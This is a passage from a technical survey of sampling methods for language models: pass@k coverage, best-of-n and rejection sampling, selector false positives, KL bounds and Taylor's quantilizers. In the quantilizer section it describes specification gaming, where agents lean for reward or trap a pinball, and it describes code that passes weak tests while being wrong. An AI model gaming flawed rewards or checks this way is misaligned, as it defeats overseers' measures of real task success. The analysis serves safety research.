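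*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains still harder problems. They are 68 conjectures from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, scored 3%, or two problems. According to Epoch AI (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Within that attempt, a model can try many ideas and learn from those that fail, so the pass@k formula can't convert the score into a chance per sample. Epoch AI also lists solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and these now cover 17 of the problems. Nobody knows how many failed attempts were made along the way, so that figure is coverage at an unknown $k$.

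Sometimes a sample fails only because it reaches the token limit before stating an answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) gave two small Qwen3.5 models 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, 84% to 90% of the samples were cut off this way, and pass@64 was 40%. Quadrupling the limit raised pass@64 to 97%. The token limit, like temperature, is part of the deployed system, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without it.

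### Why average failure falls so slowly

For a single task, the failure rate $(1-p)^k$ falls exponentially with $k$. With $p = 1\%$, it is 37% after 100 samples and 0.004% after 1,000. The average failure rate over many tasks falls far more slowly. When Brown and colleagues took 10,000 samples instead of 100, the share of MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to solve dropped by a factor of only 11, from 17.1% to 1.6%.

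Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to differences in difficulty between tasks. The simplest case is a benchmark whose tasks have values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The average failure rate across the benchmark is 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. This is a power law, in which making ten times as many attempts always divides the failure rate by about the same number, here ten. Each task's chance of failing every attempt still falls exponentially, but at its own rate. After $k$ attempts, most of the easy tasks have had a success, and the remaining failures come mainly from tasks with $p$ below about $1/k$. When $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about $1/k$ of the tasks are in that range.

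The same calculation gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after a run of failures on a task of unknown difficulty. If all values of $p$ were equally likely beforehand, that chance is $1/(k+2)$ after $k$ failures, or 8% after ten failures and 0.1% after a thousand. It falls because each failure is evidence that the task is hard, even though the attempts are independent for any given $p$.

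Real benchmarks are not evenly spread. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that only the left tail matters in the long run, meaning how thickly tasks are packed near $p = 0$. If the density of tasks near zero behaves like $C p^{\,b-1}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $b$, then for large $k$

$$\text{average failure} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. (They state the result for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.) The even spread is the case $b = 1$ and $C = 1$. A smaller $b$ means more tasks that are almost impossible and slower progress. With $b = 1/2$, ten times as many attempts reduce failures by a factor of only about three. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a true power law in the average requires this kind of tail.

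They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over problems followed a power law. The distribution of $p$ across the problems had a tail of roughly the required form. The largest $p$ was often perhaps only 0.01 or 0.1, because even the easiest problems were hard for these models.

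Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached a similar law by assuming that problems' failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The exponent fitted to Brown and colleagues' coverage curves was about 0.35, which means that halving the failures takes around seven times as many attempts. But Levi also fitted the curves well with a different model, in which attempts at the same task are correlated, so $k$ attempts help less than $k$ independent ones would. An average curve therefore can't show whether the law comes from differences in difficulty or from correlated attempts. The per-problem records support differences in difficulty, since Brown and colleagues generated the attempts independently and each problem's failures fell as the simple formula predicts.

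The theorem describes coverage as $k$ grows without limit, and no experiment can follow the curve that far. If a benchmark contains a cluster of tasks with a $10^{-20}$ chance of success per attempt, its coverage curve will follow a power law for a while and then stay flat for any feasible number of attempts. Levi's formula allows for this with an extra factor that caps coverage below 100%.

### Extrapolating beyond the samples drawn

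Because samples cost money, researchers want to draw a few per task and predict the success rate with thousands. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks and compute pass@k from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. It still requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and Singh and Singh show how much predictions depend on such an assumption.

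Suppose a researcher draws one sample for each task in a very large benchmark, and half of the samples succeed. If every task has $p = 1/2$, pass@2 is 75%. If the model always succeeds on half the tasks and never succeeds on the rest, pass@2 is 50%. One sample per task can't distinguish these two cases, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

The argument for larger $n$ is similar. The probability of any given number of successes in $n$ samples is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $n$, so the counts determine only the averages over tasks of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$. Pass@k involves $(1-p)^k$, whose expansion contains powers up to $p^k$, so for $k$ above $n$ some of the required averages are missing. Adding tasks only makes the known averages more precise. Singh and Singh construct a benchmark with a finite number of difficulty levels that yields exactly the same counts as the even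 spread at 64 samples per task. The failure rate is $1/(k+1)$ for the even spread but eventually falls exponentially for the other benchmark, so counts at a fixed $n$ can't even establish that a power law holds.

To see how much this matters in practice, they used Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 samples per problem from instruction-tuned Llama-3 models. They calculated what one could learn about failure after 1,000 attempts from only 16 or 64 samples per problem, even with unlimited problems of the same kind.

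| Problems and model | Failure after 16 attempts | Failure after 1,000, from the full records | Range compatible with 16 samples | Range compatible with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

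The failure rates at the two ends of the 16-sample range differ by a factor of 2,612 in the second row and 1.5 in the last row. This comparison is useful for estimating how many problems will stay unsolved. In coverage, however, the last row has the wider range. Its pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, compared with 92.4% to 99.997% in the second row.

The ranges are much narrower at 64 samples, so the limitation is less severe than the theorem might suggest, at least for $k$ = 1,000. How fast they narrow depends on the whole distribution of difficulty. On GSM8K, practically all of the failure after 1,000 attempts comes from one problem, which Llama-3-70B solved 13 times in 10,000, and 64 samples are enough to separate it from the rest. The theorem also has exceptions, such as when every sample on every task succeeds and only one distribution fits. However, the table leaves out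 ordinary sampling error. For an evaluation of Llama-3-8B on 128 MATH problems with 16 samples each, a simple 95% interval that allows for this error runs from practically zero to 42%.

A parametric forecast narrows the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates, and that assumption can be wrong. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution, a common choice, to the 64-sample counts. On MATH, the predicted failure rate after 1,000 attempts was too high by about 33% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger. On GSM8K, the predicted failure rate was 0.001%, but the actual rate was about 0.2%, because a smooth curve fitted to the many easy problems did not account for the one hard problem. For rare dangerous behavior, an underestimate like this would be worse than a wide range, since a single unusual prompt may account for most of the risk.

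### Lucky guesses

Pass@k credits any sample that passes the check, and many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. Random guessing can therefore score well at large $k$. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task on which a base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Answers in the AIME competition can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but even so, 1,024 random guesses at a problem include the right answer 64% of the time.

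Lucky guesses inflate pass@k most on the hardest problems, where sound solutions are rarest. Suppose a model reasons correctly through a problem once in 10,000 samples, and otherwise has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the answer. At $k$ = 1,024, its pass@k is 68%, but the chance that at least one sample contains a sound solution is only 10%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models do well at large $k$ because they can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They read many solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and found that this happened often. Their alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but replaces $c$ with the number of samples in which both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. A second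 language model, with 8 billion parameters, judges each chain several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, with up to 1,024 samples, the base model caught up with a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary pass@k but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K.

The measure depends on the judge's ability to detect bad reasoning, which Taşaltı and colleagues tested. They automatically edited 720 correct solutions. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer correct. Another changed only the final answer, and a third replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong one. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, then assessed every version. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

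| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

No judge reacted measurably to the altered number. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning matched them. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. A high CoT-Pass@K score is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, although the edits were somewhat artificial and a lenient reader might forgive one wrong number as a slip. The evidence gets weaker with more samples, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves a single flawed chain.

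The audit also found that the correction changes little for newer small models. On four sets of competition problems, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 4.1 points for these models, compared with 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models. Better reasoning may explain part of the smaller gap, but these judges can't confirm it. They approved 95% of the newer models' correct answers and 62% of the Qwen2.5 models'.

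More direct evidence suggests that rare successes can come from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought from samples in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a GSM8K problem correctly. Of these, 96 were valid, six were flawed, and three matched an incorrect answer key. On problems the model solved in at most 10% of samples, 11 chains were valid, one was flawed, and the rest were the three that matched the incorrect key. This is reassuring for school mathematics when successes are uncommon, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning is valid when only one sample in 10,000 succeeds. In that case, even a low rate of guessing could produce most of the correct answers.

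Proof checkers and thorough unit tests largely avoid this problem, so Gemma-2B's rise on CodeContests is harder to dismiss than a similar rise on MATH. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, so that flawed reasoning has fewer chances to reach the correct answer by luck. This reduces the credit for guesses, but if a genuine solution appears once in 1,000 samples, 32 attempts will miss it 97% of the time.

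## Best-of-n and rejection sampling: how selection changes the probabilities

Pass@k counts a success if any of the samples succeeds, but a deployed system usually has to return a single output. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs independently, with the same prompt and decoding settings, and returns the one the selector scores highest.

Rejection sampling uses a pass mark instead of a ranking. The system draws one output at a time and returns the first one that passes the selector's test. In practice the loop needs a maximum number of draws, because it would run forever if no output could pass.

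### How far selection can raise a probability

Best-of-n can only return an output that the model has drawn, which limits how much selection can achieve. Suppose one sample shows a behavior with probability $p$. The system can return the behavior only if at least one of its $n$ samples shows it, so

$$P(\text{returned output shows the behavior}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

The middle expression is pass@n. It is at most $np$ because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This limit holds for any selector, including a proof checker, a careless person or a program written to find exactly this behavior. It also applies to rejection sampling with a maximum of $n$ draws.

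A selector that ranks the behavior above everything else returns it whenever any sample shows it, so the probability of returning it equals the pass@n limit. If the selector instead ranks the behavior below everything else, it returns the behavior only when all $n$ samples show it, which has probability $p^n$. With $p = 1/2$ and ten samples, the probability of returning the behavior can therefore range from 0.1% to 99.9%, depending on the selector.

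The pass@n limit requires independent samples, but the simpler limit of $np$ holds even if the samples influence one another, as long as each has probability $p$ of showing the behavior. In both limits, $p$ is the probability after temperature and truncation. Both also require the system to return one of the samples unchanged, because a program that edits or combines its samples can produce something that none of them contained.

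The table shows the highest possible chance of returning a behavior, which a selector reaches if it always prefers that behavior.

| Per-sample probability | 10 samples | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 9.6% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A thousand samples make a one-in-100 behavior reliable, and 100,000 do the same for a one-in-10,000 behavior. If the behavior's probability is $10^{-6}$, 100,000 samples will not include it nine times out of ten, and at $10^{-9}$ they will almost never include it. Best-of-n can raise a behavior's probability by at most a factor of $n$, or $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 17 bits for 100,000 samples.

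### Behaviors that the selector likes but does not rank first

More samples can also make a behavior rarer, if the selector prefers something else. Suppose a sample beats the behavior's score with probability $a$, and that all outputs showing the behavior get the same score. The chance of returning the behavior is then

$$(1-a)^n - (1-a-p)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no sample beats the behavior, and the second subtracts the chance that no sample beats or shows it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for single outputs in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. With $a = 0$, the expression reduces to pass@n.

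If a behavior has probability $p$ = 1/10,000 and one sample in 1,000 scores higher, the system returns the behavior 0.01% of the time with one sample, 3.5% with a thousand, and only 0.003% with ten thousand. Ten thousand samples nearly always include a higher-scoring output. Drawing many samples therefore favors whatever output the selector ranks highest, even if people would have been satisfied with the second-ranked one.

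*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that when ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each output by $nQ^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. With ten samples, the best outputs become ten times more likely. An output at the 90th percentile becomes about four times more likely, and one at the median becomes about fifty times less likely.

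Rejection sampling, unlike best-of-n, makes every passing output more likely by the same factor. If a share $w$ of the model's outputs passes the test, each passing output becomes exactly $1/w$ times as likely, and the probability of all others drops to zero. The average number of draws is also $1/w$, so a behavior's probability can grow by at most a factor equal to the average number of draws, just as best-of-n can raise it by at most a factor of $n$ with $n$ draws. If only the behavior itself can pass, then $w = p$, and the system always returns it eventually, after $1/p$ draws on average.

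A selector can also be partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. One setting controls how much the score matters, so the method can range from plain sampling to ordinary best-of-n. The limit of $np$ applies at every setting.

### KL divergence and win rate

To measure how far selection moves the whole distribution of outputs, researchers use the KL divergence, which here is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one. Gui and colleagues' multiplier makes this easy to calculate when no two samples tie. The logarithm of the multiplier is $\log n + (n-1)\log Q$, and among returned outputs the average of $\log Q$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

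$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For $n$ = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats.

Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be much lower. Their simplest example is a model that outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and a selector that picks heads over tails. As $n$ grows, best-of-n returns heads almost every time, and the KL divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing with $n$, even though further draws only repeat outputs already sampled.

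The correction matters little for long outputs. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.002 nats for a thousand samples and a $\delta$ of one in a billion. The correction matters more for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high at about 20 samples.

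Researchers often compare the KL divergence with the win rate, which is the chance that the selector ranks the returned output above one fresh sample from the model, counting a tie as half a win. If we draw $n+1$ samples, give $n$ of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best. Without ties, best-of-n therefore wins with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for four samples and 99.9% for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate. In the coin example it never exceeds 75%, because the opponent is also heads half the time and best-of-n can then only tie.

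Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. At every KL divergence that best-of-n can reach, its win rate was within one percentage point of the highest achievable. This is a strong result, but the win rate is measured with the same selector that picks the outputs, so if the selector scores outputs badly, a 99.9% win rate is no evidence that they are good.

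### A small average can hide a large increase

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare behavior becomes much more likely. Suppose a model shows some behavior once in a million samples, and a selector picks it whenever it appears and otherwise picks at random. With a thousand samples per query, the system returns the behavior about once in 1,000 queries, a thousandfold increase. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, because the other 999 queries get the same kind of output as before.

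Conversely, limiting the KL divergence gives much weaker protection than limiting the number of samples. A new distribution could raise the probability of a behavior from one in a billion to 31%, keep the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same, and still be within 5.9 nats of the original. Best-of-n with a thousand samples has the same limit of 5.9 nats, but it can raise the probability of that behavior to at most one in a million.

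Gui and colleagues also note that models trained to stay within a certain KL divergence of the original can behave very differently even when their divergence is the same. In their experiments, response length varied widely between training methods, and the estimated divergence did not reflect this.

### The coverage profile

A different comparison of two distributions predicts whether best-of-n will succeed. It starts from a target distribution $\pi$, such as the answers of skilled demonstrators, and asks how often the model $\hat\pi$ badly underrates the target's outputs. Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

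$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the target's outputs to which the model gives no more than $1/N$ of the target's probability. Despite the name, a low value is good. If the demonstrators write a certain proof 20% of the time and the model writes it once in 10,000 samples, the demonstrators' probability is 2,000 times the model's. The proof then counts toward the share at $N$ = 1,000 but not at $N$ = 10,000.

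The link to best-of-n is easiest to see on a single prompt where every output from the target is correct. Each output that isn't underrated has a model probability of more than $1/N$ times the target's. Adding these up gives

$$p > \frac{1-\mathrm{Cov}_N}{N}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of a correct answer. If 1% of the target's outputs are underrated at $N$ = 1,000, then $p$ is above 0.00099, and 5,000 samples with a reliable checker have a chance of more than 99% of finding a correct answer.

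The average across prompts matters because the model may underrate nearly everything on some prompts and nothing on others. Chen and colleagues prove that with a number of samples proportional to $N$, best-of-n's success rate falls short of the target's by an amount of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. The target doesn't have to be right every time. If it is right only 10% of the time, and 1% of its outputs are underrated at $N/10$, the corresponding error is about 10%.

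They conclude that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. Good coverage can't be necessary for every task, because the profile compares texts rather than behaviors. A model that almost never writes the demonstrators' proof may often write a different valid one. The necessity claim is better understood as a statement about the worst case, that without good coverage of the target, best-of-n will fail on some tasks.

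The KL divergence between the target and the model is the average logarithm of the same ratio that the coverage profile compares with $N$. A low average keeps the share of badly underrated outputs down, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log N - 1 + 1/N}$$

With a KL divergence of 1 nat, at most 17% of outputs drawn from the target are at least 1,000 times less likely under the model being sampled. The guarantee improves very slowly as $N$ grows. Chen and colleagues use it to estimate that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples, or almost half a billion for 1 nat and a 5% error.

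This estimate can be far too pessimistic. If a model gives zero probability to an event missing from its training data, the KL divergence is infinite. But if the event happens once in 1,000 cases, the model misses only 0.1% of the target's outputs and may be nearly perfect on the rest.

### An experiment in which a lower loss meant worse sampling

The KL divergence can also make a model look better than it is. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the coverage profile and pass@N got worse while the KL divergence was still improving. The cross-entropy (the average loss in next-token prediction) was misleading in the same way, because it differs from the KL divergence only by a constant for a fixed data distribution.

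The experiment used small transformers trained to find a path through a graph from a start node to an end node, with eight layers of four nodes each in between. Most layers had one node that led onwards, but two layers had two, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. This made four valid paths, and the demonstrator always chose one of them. In 90% of the graphs, the demonstrator picked odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. The graph contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too hard for the model to work out.

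The model was trained first on a balanced mixture of graphs and then on the 90/10 mixture. Coverage was best partway through the second stage, when the model had learned both rules about equally well. After that, it got better at the common rule and worse at the rare one, which lowered the average loss but made the rare rule's paths harder to find by sampling.

A simplified calculation shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, and at first gives each rule's path a probability of 40%. Later it gives the common rule's path 90% and the rare rule's path 10%, which results in the lowest loss it can reach.

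| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 0.92 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Target outputs underrated at $N$ = 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with one sample | 40% | 82% |
| Success with ten samples | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The later model does much better with one sample but worse with ten samples and a checker. This fits the experiment, in which KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large $N$. Picking the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest KL divergence also gave worse results than picking it with a procedure designed for coverage.

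The researchers built the task to produce this conflict, so it doesn't show how often the conflict arises in large language models. Outside such synthetic tasks, nobody can compute the coverage profile directly, because the true probability of a human-written text is unknown. Still, a developer who plans to sample many times should test candidate models the same way, rather than assume that the model with the lowest loss is best.

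### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a method that limits selection as a safety measure. The more thoroughly a system searches for actions that score well on an incomplete goal, the more likely it is to find one with a terrible side effect. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement from the research institute where she worked, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

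Taylor's answer, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions people normally take. It ranks the actions by the stated goal and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. A 1% quantilizer therefore takes an action that someone in the trusted group might have taken and that ranks in the top 1% by the stated goal. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the probability of an action $a$ as $D(a)/q$ if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise, with a small adjustment at the boundary.

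No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm done by action $a$, then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Expected harm rises by at most a factor of $1/q$. If the trusted people cause a certain kind of accident once in a million actions, a 1% quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or be able to detect it.

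Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the average hidden harm under $D$ is below some limit, no strategy can guarantee a better worst case than a quantilizer with a suitable $q$. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work, since other methods also commonly stay close to a safe distribution.

A quantilizer is equivalent to rejection sampling that accepts only the top fraction $q$ of outputs. Best-of-n with $n = 1/q$ has the same limit on expected harm, but it distributes the increase in probability differently across outputs. The table compares the two methods for outputs without ties.

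| | Best-of-100 | 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase for any behavior | 100 times | 100 times |
| Chance of returning an output from the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Win rate against one sample | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The quantilizer has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same limit on the worst increase, but a lower one for the same KL divergence (98.7% at 3.6 nats). If the concern is a rare disaster, the worst increase matters more, which favors the quantilizer. But the difference in win rate is small, and the same comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as simpler and "almost as good".

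Best-of-n is simpler because it needs no pass mark. To imitate a 1% quantilizer without knowing the pass mark, a system can draw 1,000 outputs and return one of the ten best at random. Each output has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so across 1,000 draws no behavior becomes more than 100 times as likely as in a single draw. This takes ten times as many draws as best-of-100.

The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are harmful or any hidden benefits have a known limit. Suppose half the trusted actions have a large hidden benefit and the other half have an equally large hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but the actions that score best on the stated goal may all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of $D$ has any guarantee.

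Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a video pinball game in which the player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

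In all three environments, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than systems that maximized the flawed one. The strictest quantilizer, with $q$ = 1%, also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The tests are weak evidence against the theory, because the networks only approximated the distributions it describes and the pinball quantilizers learned from a fraction of 380 recorded games. But they do suggest that limiting harm doesn't ensure an improvement over the demonstrators.

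*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a broader objection to quantilizers that sample repeatedly from a language model and return the top output. It argues that selection makes unusually dangerous plans more likely by the same factor as unusually good ones, so any gain in power brings an equal loss of safety. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples. One reply to the post accepts the trade-off but says quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that search for the best action without any trusted distribution, not safer than the model they sample from. It considers the trade-off less important than the possibility that the trusted distribution was never safe.

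## When the selector makes mistakes

A system that draws 10,000 samples will probably produce a behavior that appears once in 10,000 attempts. It then has to recognize that sample among the 9,999 others, which is often harder. More computation makes the behavior more likely to appear but may not help the system recognize it.

### The share of accepted outputs that are correct

Suppose a selector accepts or rejects each output separately. Its hit rate, $h$, is the chance that it accepts a correct output, and its false-positive rate, $f$, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a sample is correct with probability $p$, then it is both correct and accepted with probability $hp$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

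$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose the model produces a correct output with probability $p = 10^{-4}$ and the selector accepts every correct output. If the selector's false-positive rate is $f = 10^{-3}$, only 9% of accepted outputs are correct, because 10,000 samples contain on average one correct output and ten wrong ones that the selector accepts. If $f = 10^{-6}$, 99% of accepted outputs are correct. A selector that rejects 99.9% of wrong outputs would be excellent for common behaviors, but for a rare one $f$ has to be well below $p$.

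The same comparison can be made in bits. An acceptance provides $\log_2(h/f)$ bits of evidence that the output is correct, which is about 10 bits when $h = 1$ and $f = 10^{-3}$. A behavior with $p = 10^{-4}$ is improbable by about 13 bits, so the evidence falls about 3 bits short.

Drawing more samples doesn't make up the difference. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system returns a correct output if it draws $n$ samples and picks at random among those the selector accepts:

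$$\frac{hp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad s = hp + f(1-p)$$

The factor in parentheses is the chance that the selector accepts at least one output, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The fraction in front is the share calculated above, which doesn't depend on $n$. Rejection sampling with a limit of $n$ draws has the same success rate, because the first accepted output is as likely to be correct as any later one.

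The table gives the chance of returning a correct output for $p = 10^{-4}$ and a perfect hit rate.

| False-positive rate | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

False positives hardly matter while $nf$ is far below 1, because the selector has probably not accepted any wrong output yet. Small experiments are therefore misleading. At 1,000 samples, a selector with a false-positive rate of $10^{-4}$ looks almost perfect, but it can never succeed more than half the time.

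Rejecting correct outputs is usually less serious than accepting wrong ones. If a selector never accepts a wrong output but misses half of the correct ones, the system needs twice as many samples but can still become reliable. Missing correct outputs matters more when there are few other samples to choose from. In data that Iyengar analyzed from a software agent, a language model judged whether each attempted fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, discarding the fixes that the model rated below 50% lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

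### Proof checkers, unit tests and people

Proof checkers come closest to a false-positive rate of zero. If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is true. But the checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so a valid proof may still prove a different theorem.

Unit tests are weaker because they try a program on a limited number of inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the selector and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. In one task, a program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a version that also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed the original tests because they contained only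 whole numbers.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found CodeContests problems that allow several correct outputs but whose tests accept only one. A correct program passes only if it happens to produce that output, so it takes more samples to get one that passes.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt. Those models can't reach that accuracy with any number of samples if selection relies on the original tests.

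Iyengar appears to find the opposite, that false-positive rates on HumanEval rise with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both results can be true, since a strong model writes few wrong programs but makes subtler mistakes. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If another model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

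A selector's false-positive rate depends on the model that supplies the outputs, so a developer who changes the model has to measure the rate again. Reward models have a similar problem that is easier to fix. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models on a set of mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when he set a separate pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

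People can judge qualities that no program can test, but reviewing 10,000 solutions at a minute each would take one person about 167 hours. It is more practical to let a program reject most of them first. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$, about 11 of 10,000 samples pass, and a competent reader could probably find the correct one among them in a few minutes. A selector can therefore be very useful as a filter even if it makes too many mistakes to return a rare output automatically.

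### Majority votes and the selection plateau

A majority vote counts the final answers and returns the most common one, without judging the quality of any output. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the model, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer.

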